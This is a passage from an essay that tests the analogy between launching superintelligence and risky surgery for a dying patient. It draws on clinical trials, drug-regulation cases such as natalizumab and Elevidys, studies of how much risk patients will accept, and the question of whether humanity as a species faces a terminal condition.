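Waiting was also an option for many heart patients. *Coronary artery surgery study (CASS)*, one of the seven trials, found similar survival in its two groups and concluded that patients like those in the trial could safely put off surgery until their symptoms worsened. Only 4.7 per cent a year of those who started on medicines went on to have surgery. The case for waiting may be stronger now because medicines have improved. *Coronary artery bypass surgery plus medical therapy versus medical therapy alone*, the plan for a new review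 of the evidence, mentions an analysis in which the survival benefit of surgery was no longer statistically significant when only newer studies were included.

### Donor stem-cell transplants for leukaemia

Doctors accept a higher death rate when they treat acute leukaemia with a transplant of blood-forming cells from a donor. They first give chemotherapy, sometimes with radiation, to suppress the patient's bone marrow. Then they infuse the donor's cells, which rebuild the blood and the immune system. The new immune cells can destroy leukaemia that survived the chemotherapy, but they can also attack the patient's skin, gut and liver. Until they are working properly, an ordinary infection may be fatal. Researchers estimate treatment-related mortality by counting the patients who die without a relapse.

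In 2023, Martin Bornhäuser and colleagues reported in *JAMA Oncology* on a trial of 143 adults aged up to 60 whose intermediate-risk acute myeloid leukaemia was in remission after chemotherapy. Within two years, 9 per cent of those assigned to an immediate transplant had died without a relapse, compared with 2 per cent of those assigned to more chemotherapy. But leukaemia returned in 20 per cent of the transplant group, compared with 58 per cent of the chemotherapy group.

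Even so, the transplant group did not live longer. After two years, 74 per cent were alive, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but in a trial of that size the difference could be due to chance. Patients whose leukaemia came back after chemotherapy could still have a transplant then, while those who stayed well had avoided its dangers. So even when a treatment is much better at controlling a fatal disease, patients may have no reason to have it straight away if they can still have it later.

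A 2009 analysis by John Koreth and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* pooled 24 trials with more than 6,000 patients. Among people whose leukaemia was likely to return, those with a suitable donor had a death rate 27 per cent lower than those without one. The reduction was 17 per cent for patients at intermediate risk, and those with the most favourable type did not benefit. As with bypass surgery, the patients with the worst outlook had the most to gain. The result from Bornhäuser and colleagues suggests that these older trials cannot settle what is best for an intermediate-risk patient today.

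Transplants have become safer too. At the Fred Hutchinson centre in Seattle, Ted Gooley and colleagues found in 2010 that the rate of death without relapse in the first 200 days had fallen by about 60 per cent in a decade, after allowing for differences between patients. George McDonald and colleagues found a further fall of about a third over the following ten years. Waiting a decade would have given patients the equivalent of Bostrom's more skilful surgeon, but people with aggressive leukaemia accepted the older, more dangerous transplant because the disease would probably have killed them before then.

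### Early-phase cancer trials

People who join phase 1 trials resemble Bostrom's heart patient more than most bypass patients do. These trials test a new drug or combination on small groups of patients to find a safe dose. Most participants have cancer that has resisted the usual treatments. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients* describes 414 participants, nearly half of whom had already had at least three treatments. Median survival for the whole group was 10.1 months, and 17.4 per cent died of any cause within 90 days.

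The drugs themselves rarely kill patients in phase 1 cancer trials. A 2022 analysis by Dai Chihara and colleagues covered 13,847 patients with solid tumours in trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Healio's *Response rates nearly double in phase 1 trials of cancer therapies* (2023) reports that treatment killed 0.7 per cent of these patients, including deaths only possibly due to the drugs. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 12.2 per cent of patients, including 2.7 per cent whose tumours disappeared completely.

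The ASCO Post's *Analysis of Outcomes in NCI-Sponsored Phase I Trials in Solid Tumors* reports that response rates nearly doubled over the two decades with no rise in treatment-related mortality, though the improvement varied by type of cancer. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, which has more recent data on children, reports responses in 25.2 per cent of 242 courses of trial treatment. On a child's first trial, the response rate was 54.2 per cent for blood cancers and 18.8 per cent for solid tumours outside the brain.

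*Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, an earlier review of 170 trials, treats tumour shrinkage as a stand-in for benefit, because shrinkage is not a cure and does not always mean longer survival. Most participants in phase 1 trials neither die from the drug nor see their tumours shrink. A patient deciding whether to enter a trial therefore has to allow for the likelihood that the drug will only cause side effects. Bostrom's simplest calculation does not include this kind of outcome, since it assumes that anyone who survives the launch lives for 1,400 years on average.

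The low death rate is largely a result of how researchers run these trials. They usually give a few patients a dose well below the one they expect to need, and raise it for the next few only if the first group tolerates it. Although the participants are already dying and a crude reading of the break-even rule might seem to allow it, researchers don't start with a high dose to save time, because they don't yet know whether the drug works and a high dose could kill a patient who would otherwise have lived another ten months.

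Many trial participants misunderstand what they are joining. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named this problem the therapeutic misconception in 1982. Strictly, it means failing to see that a trial follows a research plan, whereas an ordinary doctor chooses treatment for the individual patient. Writers often use the term more loosely for patients who overestimate their own chance of benefit, an error that bioethicists also call therapeutic misestimation. Rebecca Pentz and colleagues reported in 2012 that about two-thirds of the 95 people they interviewed in phase 1 cancer trials held the misconception in the strict sense.

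Naoko Takebe, who worked on the analysis of the sponsored trials, says in the National Cancer Institute's *Phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants* that the general view of these trials has not kept up with improvements in the drugs. Outsiders may be too pessimistic about phase 1 trials while the people who enter them are too hopeful. Even after the recent improvement, most participants with solid tumours do not respond.

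The misconception weakens one argument for the third premise, that a patient facing death may reasonably accept a large risk. The argument is that desperate people often agree to dangerous or unproven treatment. If they agree because they overestimate its chance of working, or because they think it was designed around their needs, their agreement is poor evidence that the risk was worth taking.

### The National Emphysema Treatment Trial

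Emphysema destroys the walls of the lungs' air sacs, so the lungs swell and trap stale air. In the 1990s, surgeons in the United States began treating severe cases by cutting away the most damaged parts, to give the rest of the lung room to work. Many patients seemed to improve, and demand grew before any large trial had compared the operation with ordinary care. The National Emphysema Treatment Trial made that comparison. All its patients completed a programme of exercise and breathing training and were then assigned to surgery or medical treatment.

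In 2001 the investigators reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had stopped enrolling patients who could force out no more than a fifth of the normal volume of air in one second and who also had either evenly spread lung damage or a severely reduced ability to pass gas from the lungs into the blood. Of the 69 such patients assigned to surgery, 16 per cent died within 30 days, compared with none of the 70 on medical treatment.

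Over the whole follow-up period, the surgical patients in this group died at a rate of 0.43 deaths per person per year, nearly four times the rate of 0.11 among those on medical treatment. Six months after the operation, the survivors of surgery could walk slightly further and breathe slightly better, but their quality of life was about the same as that of the patients on medical treatment.

These people were gravely ill and had little prospect of recovery, but they had more to lose than a quick reading of the surgical analogy suggests. Without surgery, their death rate was 0.11 per person per year, so roughly nine out of ten could expect to survive the next twelve months. Their badly damaged lungs also made an operation more dangerous, and because the damage was often spread evenly, the surgeon had no obviously useless part to remove.

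The trial continued with other patients, and its final results in 2003 differed sharply between groups. Surgery roughly halved the risk of death for patients whose damage was mainly in the upper lungs and who had a low capacity for exercise. It roughly doubled the risk for those who had damage elsewhere and could still exercise fairly well. In bypass surgery, the patients in greatest danger from their disease had gained most, but that rule did not hold for emphysema, and nobody could have predicted from the severity of the disease alone who would benefit.

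A fatal condition is therefore not enough to support the third premise of the argument about superintelligence. The break-even formula includes the gain from a successful treatment. But anyone who argues directly from "the patient will die anyway" to "the patient should accept a large risk" leaves out that gain, which is where the calculation went wrong for the emphysema patients.

### The conditions for accepting a dangerous treatment

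Doctors in these cases could compare the deaths from surgery with how quickly people with a left main blockage or a weakened heart had died when treated with medicines instead. Where the outlook without surgery was good, as for the low-risk heart patients, even a small operative risk was hard to justify. Operations on people who feel well raise further questions, which are discussed under "Whether humanity has a terminal condition".

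These treatments also had a measured benefit or, in phase 1 trials, a procedure for looking for one while keeping the danger low. The dangerous treatments that became standard had been shown to lengthen survival in identifiable groups of patients. Surgeons sometimes operated before there was such evidence, as they did with bypass surgery, and a strong result in one group did not justify operating on everyone else with the same disease.

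A dangerous treatment also has to do better than safer ones. Many heart patients can have angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside with a balloon and often leaves a small tube, called a stent, to hold it open. In New York registry data that Eagle and colleagues reproduce, patients with a single diseased artery, other than the main one down the front of the heart, had better survival after angioplasty than after bypass surgery. For complex disease, survival is better after bypass surgery. *Impact of on-pump and off-pump coronary artery bypass grafting on 10-year mortality* reports that 25.6 per cent of patients had died ten years after conventional bypass surgery, compared with 28.4 per cent after angioplasty. If patients could choose only between surgery and no treatment, many would miss the option that was best for them.

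Finally, patients could refuse surgery, and could often change their minds. Everyone in the trial by Velazquez and colleagues gave written consent, and 9 per cent of those assigned to surgery never had it. In the seven older trials, a quarter of the patients who started on medicines had a bypass within five years. In all of these trials, other patients' decisions did not affect the prognosis of a patient who refused the operation. The section "Whose consent would be needed" covers the rules that make such consent valid.

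## How drug regulators and patients weigh a risk of death

A surgeon and a patient decide only about that patient's treatment, but a drug regulator decides for everyone with a disease, and its mistakes can reach thousands of people before anyone notices them. With superintelligence, a few people would also be deciding for many, so drug approval is a closer precedent than surgery in that respect.

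### The FDA's framework

A company may market a new drug in the United States only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective for its intended use. Every drug can do harm, so the FDA treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA explains how it weighs the two in its 2023 guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*.

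Reviewers work through a table with four rows. The first row covers the condition, including how it progresses, how long it lasts and how it affects patients' lives. The second covers existing treatments, including their side effects and the patients they don't help. For the third row, the drug's benefits, reviewers ask how large and lasting the effect is, and whether the trials measured something that matters to patients or only a stand-in for it. The last row covers the drug's risks and what doctors can do about them. Reviewers give less weight to a side effect that doctors can detect early and reverse than to one that occurs without warning.

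For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They then reach an overall conclusion without using a formula. The FDA describes the assessment as inevitably qualitative and subjective. Companies may submit models that combine benefits and risks into one result. The agency considers these models, but they don't determine its conclusion.

The first two rows largely determine how much risk the FDA will tolerate in the fourth. It accepts more danger when a disease is serious and nothing else works, and less when patients have safer options or when a preventive drug would go to healthy people. A one-in-1,000 chance of death might be a minor drawback in a drug for a lethal cancer, but it would keep a new headache pill from being approved. The FDA therefore has no single acceptable risk of death that anyone could apply to AI.

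A serious disease also makes the FDA more tolerant of uncertainty. It may accept small trials when few people have the disease. It can also grant accelerated approval based on early signs of benefit while the company runs further trials to confirm them. But the FDA accepts the greater risk or uncertainty only if there is substantial evidence that the drug works. Some seriously ill patients can get unapproved drugs through a separate program called expanded access, but a company cannot market a drug solely because the patients who would take it are dying.

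When a drug has a serious risk, the FDA looks for ways to reduce it. The agency may limit the drug to patients who stand to gain most, or find that a lower dose keeps most of the benefit. The case for a drug is also stronger if patients can tell early whether it is helping, because those it doesn't help can stop taking it.

The FDA sometimes refuses to approve a drug that some patients would knowingly accept. It may do so when most people would gain little, the harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody can tell in advance who would benefit. The agency also counts some harms to people who never chose the drug. With opioid painkillers, for example, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people other than the patient.

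Like the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies on judgement and sets no general ceiling on deaths. Its committee for human medicines lists a drug's main good and bad effects in an "effects table", with the size of each effect and the strength of the evidence. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the European Commission takes the legal decision.

### Natalizumab for multiple sclerosis

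In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Patients with relapsing forms have attacks that cause problems such as weakness or loss of vision, and many become gradually more disabled. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion that keeps immune cells from entering the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004, after about a year of trial results.

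In 2006, Chris Polman and colleagues published the two-year results of one of the main trials of natalizumab. Among 942 patients, those on the drug had 68 per cent fewer relapses in the first year than those on a placebo. After two years, disability had worsened in 17 per cent of the natalizumab group and 29 per cent of the placebo group.

When the FDA approved natalizumab, nobody taking it was known to have had progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills or severely disables. Three months later, the manufacturer suspended sales because two trial participants had developed PML, and one had died. Both had taken the drug for more than two years, according to FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*. Investigators then found a third case, also fatal, in a patient who had taken it for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut.

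Tarek Yousry and colleagues checked more than 3,000 trial participants for the infection and in 2006 estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment. The estimate was based on only three cases, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

If the results of the main trial held for other patients, treating 1,000 people for two years would prevent disability from worsening in about 120 of them and cause roughly one brain infection. A brain infection is far worse than a step down in mobility, so these numbers alone can't show whether the benefit justifies the risk, but they help explain why the FDA's advisers wanted the drug back. In *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, the neurologist Brian Apatoff, a paid speaker for the manufacturer, called the drug highly effective and reported that the advisory panel supported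 its return with restrictions, including a compulsory patient registry.

The FDA approved natalizumab's return to the market in June 2006. According to FDA's *Natalizumab* (2006), the agency intended the drug for patients who had not responded well to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients were to take it on its own, because nobody knew how other immune drugs might change the risk. A presentation at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the other conditions. Only certified providers could prescribe natalizumab, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Doctors had to document that they had counselled each patient, and they had to examine patients after three months, after six months and every six months thereafter.

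The estimated risk kept changing. In 2009, Practical Neurology reported that the manufacturer's head of drug safety put it at 1.2 per 10,000, far below the earlier estimate. That figure understated the danger, which grows the longer patients take the drug, because many had not yet taken it for long. By September 2013 there were 401 cases.

By then doctors could also test patients' blood for antibodies to the virus that causes PML. The National Academies presentation gives these risks for patients who tested positive:

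| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immune-suppressing drugs | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | Under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Years 3 and 4 | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| Years 5 and 6 | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

The average risk of one in 1,000 hid large differences between patients, and in 2006 doctors had no good way to tell who was in most danger. They learned this by treating people and counting infections. Russell Katz, who led the FDA's neurology division, credited the restricted programme in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* with giving the agency a running count of cases, which let it update the drug's label quickly, but he ended his summary by asking, "Does it really help?"

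Natalizumab is a precedent for allowing a sometimes fatal treatment back on sale. When the FDA allowed its return, the agency had trial evidence of a large benefit and a rough estimate of the danger. Patients had few good alternatives, and anyone who became worried could skip the next infusion.

### The gene therapy Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys muscle and almost always affects boys. Most patients lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. Patients receive it in a single infusion, so they cannot stop treatment if something goes wrong.

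In 2023, the FDA granted accelerated approval to a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (DMD) for children aged four and five who could walk. A year later, it extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk (AABB, *FDA Expands Approval of Gene Therapy for Patients with DMD*, 2024).

The main trial had missed its goal. It enrolled 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to BioPharm International (2024), the FDA relied on more favourable secondary results and also considered the severity of the disease and the lack of other treatments. These last two considerations, the first two rows of the framework, appear to have made up for weak evidence of benefit, the third row. KFF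 Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta's Duchenne Gene Therapy* summarises a report by the news site STAT that a senior official, Peter Marks, had overruled his staff.

In March and June 2025, Sarepta disclosed the deaths of two boys, neither of whom could walk, from acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta reports 2nd death after DMD gene therapy Elevidys* reports that more than 900 patients had been treated by then, of whom 140 could not walk. The crude death rate from liver failure among those 140 was therefore 1.4 per cent, though with only two deaths the true risk could be from about 0.2 to 5 per cent. None of the roughly 760 other patients had died of liver failure, but their risk could still be as high as 0.4 per cent.

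Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. Then, in July, the FDA (2025) reported a third death from liver failure, in a man who had received a different Sarepta gene therapy delivered by the same type of virus. The FDA asked the company to halt all Elevidys shipments, and the company refused. Within days, it announced that it would pause shipments from 22 July, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025).

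The agency also investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Removes Voluntary Hold on Ambulatory Patients Taking Elevidys* (2025) reports that the agency concluded the treatment had not caused his death and recommended lifting the pause for patients who could walk.

That same month, the EMA's committee recommended refusing Elevidys for children aged three to seven who could walk, because the main trial had not shown that it improved their movement. In the United States, children aged four and over in that group could still receive it. Two competent regulators reached opposite conclusions from the same main trial, which can easily happen when a decision depends on judgement.

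In November 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of Elevidys for patients who could not walk. It also added its most prominent kind of warning to the label and ordered Sarepta to monitor 200 treated patients for at least a year. The FDA now instructs doctors to test patients' livers weekly for at least three months, and patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months.

The approval remained restricted a year later, and Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) blamed the narrower label for lower sales. The company is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can prevent liver injury in about 25 patients who cannot walk. It expects 12-week results in early 2027. Sarepta has reported that older boys who could walk still benefited after two years, but BioSpace's *Sarepta could be 'potential turnaround story' with catalysts lined up into 2027* notes that this analysis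 covered only 25 patients and compared them with people outside the trials.

The patients who lost access had the more advanced disease. Both deaths from Elevidys were in that group, and no trial had confirmed that the treatment helped them. By the reasoning that dying people have little to lose, these patients had the strongest claim to a risky treatment. But the sickest patients can also be the ones a treatment is most likely to kill, as the emphysema trial had shown.

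### How researchers measure the risk patients would accept

A regulator can ask patients how much risk they would take. Their maximum acceptable risk is the highest chance of a given harm that they would accept for a given benefit. Researchers measure it in two main ways.

In a standard gamble, a patient imagines choosing between living with their disease for the rest of their life and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them immediately. The interviewer adjusts the chance of death until the patient finds the two options equally attractive. If that happens at 10 per cent, the patient's maximum acceptable risk for a cure is 10 per cent.

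This is the same break-even risk, but the patient states it directly. Health economists also use it to calculate quality weights for QALYs. A patient who would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of death for a cure values a year with the disease at 0.9 of a healthy year.

Mark Thompson reported in 1986 that people with rheumatoid arthritis would accept, on average, a 27 per cent risk of death for a complete cure. Arthritis is painful and disabling but seldom kills quickly, so most of them would have been giving up years of expected life. Surgeons and their patients usually accept risks well below the point where treatment would start to reduce life expectancy, but Thompson's respondents were willing to go beyond it. This gives some support to the premise that a patient may reasonably accept a large risk.

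A choice experiment asks a series of easier questions. Each one presents two imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, and the patient picks one. A question for someone with multiple sclerosis might look like this:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses over the next five years | 4 | 1 |
| Years until disability gets worse | 3 | 5 |
| Chance of dying from a side effect each year | None | 5 in 1,000 |

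Researchers infer the maximum acceptable risk from patients' choices, so nobody has to name one. They vary the numbers from question to question and work out from the answers how much each feature matters. Suppose, using invented values, that avoiding a relapse is worth 0.2 points to the average patient, an extra year before disability worsens is worth 0.3, and each additional one-in-1,000 yearly risk of death subtracts 0.3. Treatment B's benefits are then worth 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. An added yearly risk of four in 1,000 would cancel them exactly, so the maximum acceptable risk is 0.4 per cent a year.

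When its risk of death is five in 1,000, Treatment B scores 0.3 points below Treatment A. In the usual statistical model, the chance that a patient picks B is then 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 43 per cent. Under this model, many patients would therefore choose B even though its risk is above the average maximum acceptable risk.

In 2007 the health economist F. Reed Johnson and colleagues published a survey that used this method to study the side effects that had led to natalizumab's withdrawal from the market. The 580 respondents, all with Crohn's disease, chose between treatments with different effects on their symptoms and different risks of death from PML, serious infection or lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. On average, respondents would accept some added risk of death for better control of their symptoms, but less than 1 per cent a year even for large improvements.

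Their 2009 study surveyed 651 Americans with multiple sclerosis. For a treatment with the benefits of Treatment B, respondents would on average accept a yearly risk of 0.38 per cent of death or disability from PML, 0.39 per cent of death from liver failure, or 0.48 per cent of death from leukaemia. A yearly risk of 0.48 per cent adds up to about 4.7 per cent over ten years.

The average patient in that survey would therefore have accepted natalizumab's estimated risk in 2006 of less than 0.1 per cent a year. The same patient might have refused the drug if they belonged to the highest-risk group identified by 2013. That group's risk of 13 in 1,000 over two years is about 0.65 per cent a year, well above the 0.38 per cent that respondents would accept for PML. The comparison is approximate because natalizumab's benefits did not exactly match those in the survey.

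### How far to trust the answers

The wording of a risk can change which treatment people choose. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Out of every 100 people, 10 would die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, but more of the surgery patients would be alive after five years. Some participants saw these figures as numbers of survivors and others as numbers of deaths. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported that 18 per cent chose radiation when shown survivors and 44 per cent when shown deaths. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

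Surveys about launching superintelligence would be open to the same effect. The same risk can be described as a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies or an 80 per cent chance that everyone lives, and campaigners on either side would know which wording helps their case.

People also struggle with very small probabilities. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked how much people would pay to reduce a risk. Someone who cared only about their chance of dying should pay roughly ten times as much for a reduction ten times as large, but people's answers usually rose by much less. Respondents in a choice experiment may treat one in 1,000 and five in 1,000 simply as "low" and "higher". The gap between 0.38 and 0.48 per cent in the multiple sclerosis study is therefore too small to mean much.

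Averages also hide disagreement among patients. If half would accept no risk of death and the other half would accept 0.8 per cent, the average of 0.4 per cent describes none of them. The FDA considers preference studies most useful when patients' views differ widely, when the risks are large or uncertain compared with the benefits, or when patients and doctors are likely to value different things. It wants these studies to have a broad sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance. But even a very good preference study cannot make up for a lack of evidence that the drug works.

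These surveys can't show what risk people would accept for superintelligence. Bostrom's simplest calculation offers about 1,400 years of healthy life, while the largest reward in any of these studies was a cure for one disease. People with multiple sclerosis who refuse a 1 per cent yearly risk for fewer relapses might accept far more for a life many times longer. Thompson's interviews suggest that some people would accept a large risk for a large enough benefit, but the patients were only answering a question and did not have to take the treatment.

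### What approval permits

FDA approval allows a company to sell a drug for a stated use but doesn't require anyone to take it. In 2006, a patient could get natalizumab only if the FDA allowed it, a certified doctor prescribed it and the patient agreed after hearing about the risk. Any of the three could refuse, and a patient who refused faced no danger from other people's infusions.

A regulator can approve a dangerous drug more easily because its decision only limits the risks patients may choose, and those who want less risk can decline. Suppose half of a group of patients would accept no risk of death and the other half would accept up to 0.8 per cent. If the regulator approved a drug with a risk of 0.4 per cent, the first half could decline it and the second could take it. A launch of superintelligence with the same risk would expose both halves, because individuals could not opt out,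 a problem discussed in "Whose consent would be needed".

Some people propose that governments license AI as they license drugs (see "What must be known before a dangerous treatment is given"). A licensing agency could demand evidence and refuse launches that were too dangerous. But if it approved a launch, it would also be accepting the risk on the public's behalf, whereas patients decide for themselves whether to take an approved drug. The agency therefore could not justify a high risk by pointing to the risks the FDA lets willing patients accept.

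## Whether humanity has a terminal condition

The argument's first premise is that without superintelligence, each of the eight billion people now alive will die within decades. In the comparison with surgery, the patient could be either an individual person or the human species. An individual is certain to die, but the species has so far survived as earlier generations died.

### Persons and the species

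"Everyone dies" means different things in the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in Bostrom's answer that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. In the book, everyone dies at roughly the same time and nobody is left, whereas in Bostrom's answer people die one after another over about a century, while others have children. He correctly adds that "most people are already dead". Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born, of whom about eight billion are alive. But the same figures show that a species can still be growing after more than nine-tenths of its members have died, one at a time.

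| Claim | A living person | The human species |
|---|---|---|
| Will die without superintelligence | Almost certainly, within decades | No known cause makes this likely soon |
| Faces a rising risk of death | Yes, as the body ages | Possibly, as weapons improve |
| Could gain from a successful launch | A longer and healthier life | Protection against other catastrophes |
| Would die in a failed launch | Yes | Yes |

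In this analogy, individual people have the fatal diagnosis, but the operation is performed on all of humanity. A failed bypass kills someone who was already dying, whereas a failed AI launch would kill eight billion people who would otherwise have died at different times, and would also end the human species, which had no terminal condition.

On a strict person-affecting view, this is not a mistake, because humanity has no interests beyond those of the people alive now. But then the argument shows only what might be good for each of those eight billion people. Anyone who says that humanity is dying anyway is claiming more. "One patient's death and the death of everyone" considers how much the loss of later generations should count.

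### The species' own prognosis

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which limits how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes can be. From that record, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded in 2019 that this risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000. At that rate the species could expect to last another 14,000 years, or 350 times the average person's remaining life expectancy.

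Bostrom is concerned with newer dangers, and thinks the risk to civilisation will probably rise as people develop other powerful technologies. He thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help governments avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and foresee the results of large decisions. Replying to commenters on LessWrong, he added that catastrophes short of extinction also matter here, because a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered. If people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, he said, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

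In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would destroy humanity's prospects within a century. The estimates include permanent collapse as well as extinction. His figures for everything except AI add up to about 9 per cent, or slightly under 0.1 per cent a year. He put the danger from AI at 10 per cent.

Another commenter under Bostrom's post pointed out that building superintelligence to escape these dangers makes sense only if its own risk is smaller than their combined risk over several decades. On Ord's figures, that combined risk would take more than two centuries to reach 20 per cent. If the species is the patient and safety improves by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in Binder's timing model is when the risk is just under 2 per cent. In Bostrom's model, with living people as the patients, it is when the risk is 32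 per cent. A species in this position has serious risk factors but not a terminal illness, and treating it as the patient justifies only a small gamble.

### Ageing as the disease

The case for a terminal condition is far stronger for individual people than for humanity. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, and most result from diseases that become common with age. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. That increase accounts for almost all of the difference between a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and one of 1,400.

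Curing the diseases one by one would achieve much less. Demographers have calculated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, because most of the people saved would soon die of another age-related cause. So it is reasonable to treat ageing as the underlying condition and heart disease, cancer and dementia as its complications. Ageing affects everyone who lives long enough, it gets steadily worse, and no treatment stops it.

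Some people don't see death after a long life as a medical failure. One commenter told Bostrom that societies give extreme longevity no priority, and that people mostly regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. The paper examines a related view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. He accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later, because the gain from success would be smaller and young people would be risking the normal lifespan they could otherwise expect.

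Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, pain and loneliness that now accompany it. He cites a 1998 study in which Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This is good evidence that very old people value being alive, and it counts against the idea that people near death have little to lose. However, the patients were not considering a gamble for centuries of youth, and they might have answered that question differently.

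### Months to live and decades to live

Bostrom's heart patient has several months left to live, while the average person has 40 years. The break-even rule doesn't reflect this difference, because a heart patient with six months to live who could gain 20 years from surgery has almost the same break-even risk as the world population.

The two cases differ once waiting is possible. If that heart patient's risk of death stays constant, the chance of surviving a one-year delay is about 14 per cent. For the average person worldwide, it is 97.5 per cent in Bostrom's model and over 99 per cent at the present death rate. Suppose that each year of delay makes the procedure 5 per cent safer. By the waiting formula, the heart patient should have surgery immediately at any risk below about 95 per cent, while the world should wait until the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. Much of the analogy's urgency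 therefore comes from the heart patient's short life expectancy, which most people do not share.

American hospice rules give a rough idea of what doctors mean by terminal. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covers hospice care for patients whom doctors expect to live six months or less. The heart patient would qualify, but a healthy thirty-year-old would not.

Some people do have the heart patient's prognosis, as Bostrom says of the elderly and the gravely ill. Roughly 62 million people will die in the next year, and a cure that arrives afterwards won't help them. A surgeon could operate only on the dying, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk.

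### Preventive treatment and the ARUBA trial

For most people, a closer medical comparison is preventive treatment, in which a patient who may have decades left accepts an immediate danger to avoid a later one. One example is treating an arteriovenous malformation of the brain, a tangle of vessels through which blood passes directly from arteries to veins. It can burst and cause a disabling or fatal stroke, but many never do. Doctors can cut it out, block it with material injected through a thin tube, or close it gradually with focused radiation. All of these treatments can cause a stroke.

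Jay Mohr and colleagues tested whether treatment was worthwhile in ARUBA, a randomised trial whose first results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2014. They enrolled 226 adults in nine countries. Some had headaches or seizures, but no one's malformation had ever bled. The researchers assigned about half to intervention and the rest to medical management alone, which meant treating symptoms and leaving the malformation in place. They then counted deaths and strokes that caused symptoms.

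In April 2013 the trial's safety board recommended ending enrolment because the patients on medical management alone were doing much better. After an average of 33 months, 30.7 per cent of the intervention group had died or had a stroke, compared with 10.1 per cent of those on medical management. In the final report, published in 2020 and covering an average of 50 months, the figures were 41 of 116 patients in the intervention group and 15 of 110 on medical management. Nearly all of these events were strokes. Six patients died, four of them in the intervention group.

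Many neurosurgeons thought the researchers had stopped following patients too soon. Treatment does most of its harm early, whereas an untreated malformation can bleed at any time in the rest of a patient's life. The participants were in their mid-forties on average, so many could expect to live another three or four decades. Radiation also takes two or three years to close a malformation, and until then the patient faces the risk of bleeding as well as the risk of treatment. When enrolment ended, the researchers had hoped to follow the patients for five more years, but the final report covered much less time.

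Critics also objected to the choice of treatments and patients. Few participants had open surgery, which many surgeons consider the best option for small, easily reached malformations. Of 726 eligible people, 500 declined to take part or had their treatment chosen outside the trial. If doctors had steered the best candidates for surgery away from ARUBA, its results would make intervention look worse than it is when skilled doctors perform it.

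Longer follow-up could favour intervention in this trial, but intervention would have to work almost perfectly for many years just to make up for its early harm. Untreated patients died or had a stroke at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year. If that rate continued and nobody in the intervention group ever had another stroke, the untreated group would take about 13 years from the start to reach the intervention group's total. A patient of 45 may well live that long, so the trial doesn't settle what is best over a lifetime.

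The rate of 3.4 per cent is close to the 2.5 per cent yearly death rate in Bostrom's model, and a launch would also do its harm at the start. On his assumptions, a launch with a 20 per cent risk would leave fewer of today's people alive, on average, for the first nine years. At a 50 per cent risk, the survivors' lower death rate would take more than 28 years to make up the loss. Anyone who judged the launch by its first few years would therefore underestimate its benefit, and the neurosurgeons make the same criticism of ARUBA.

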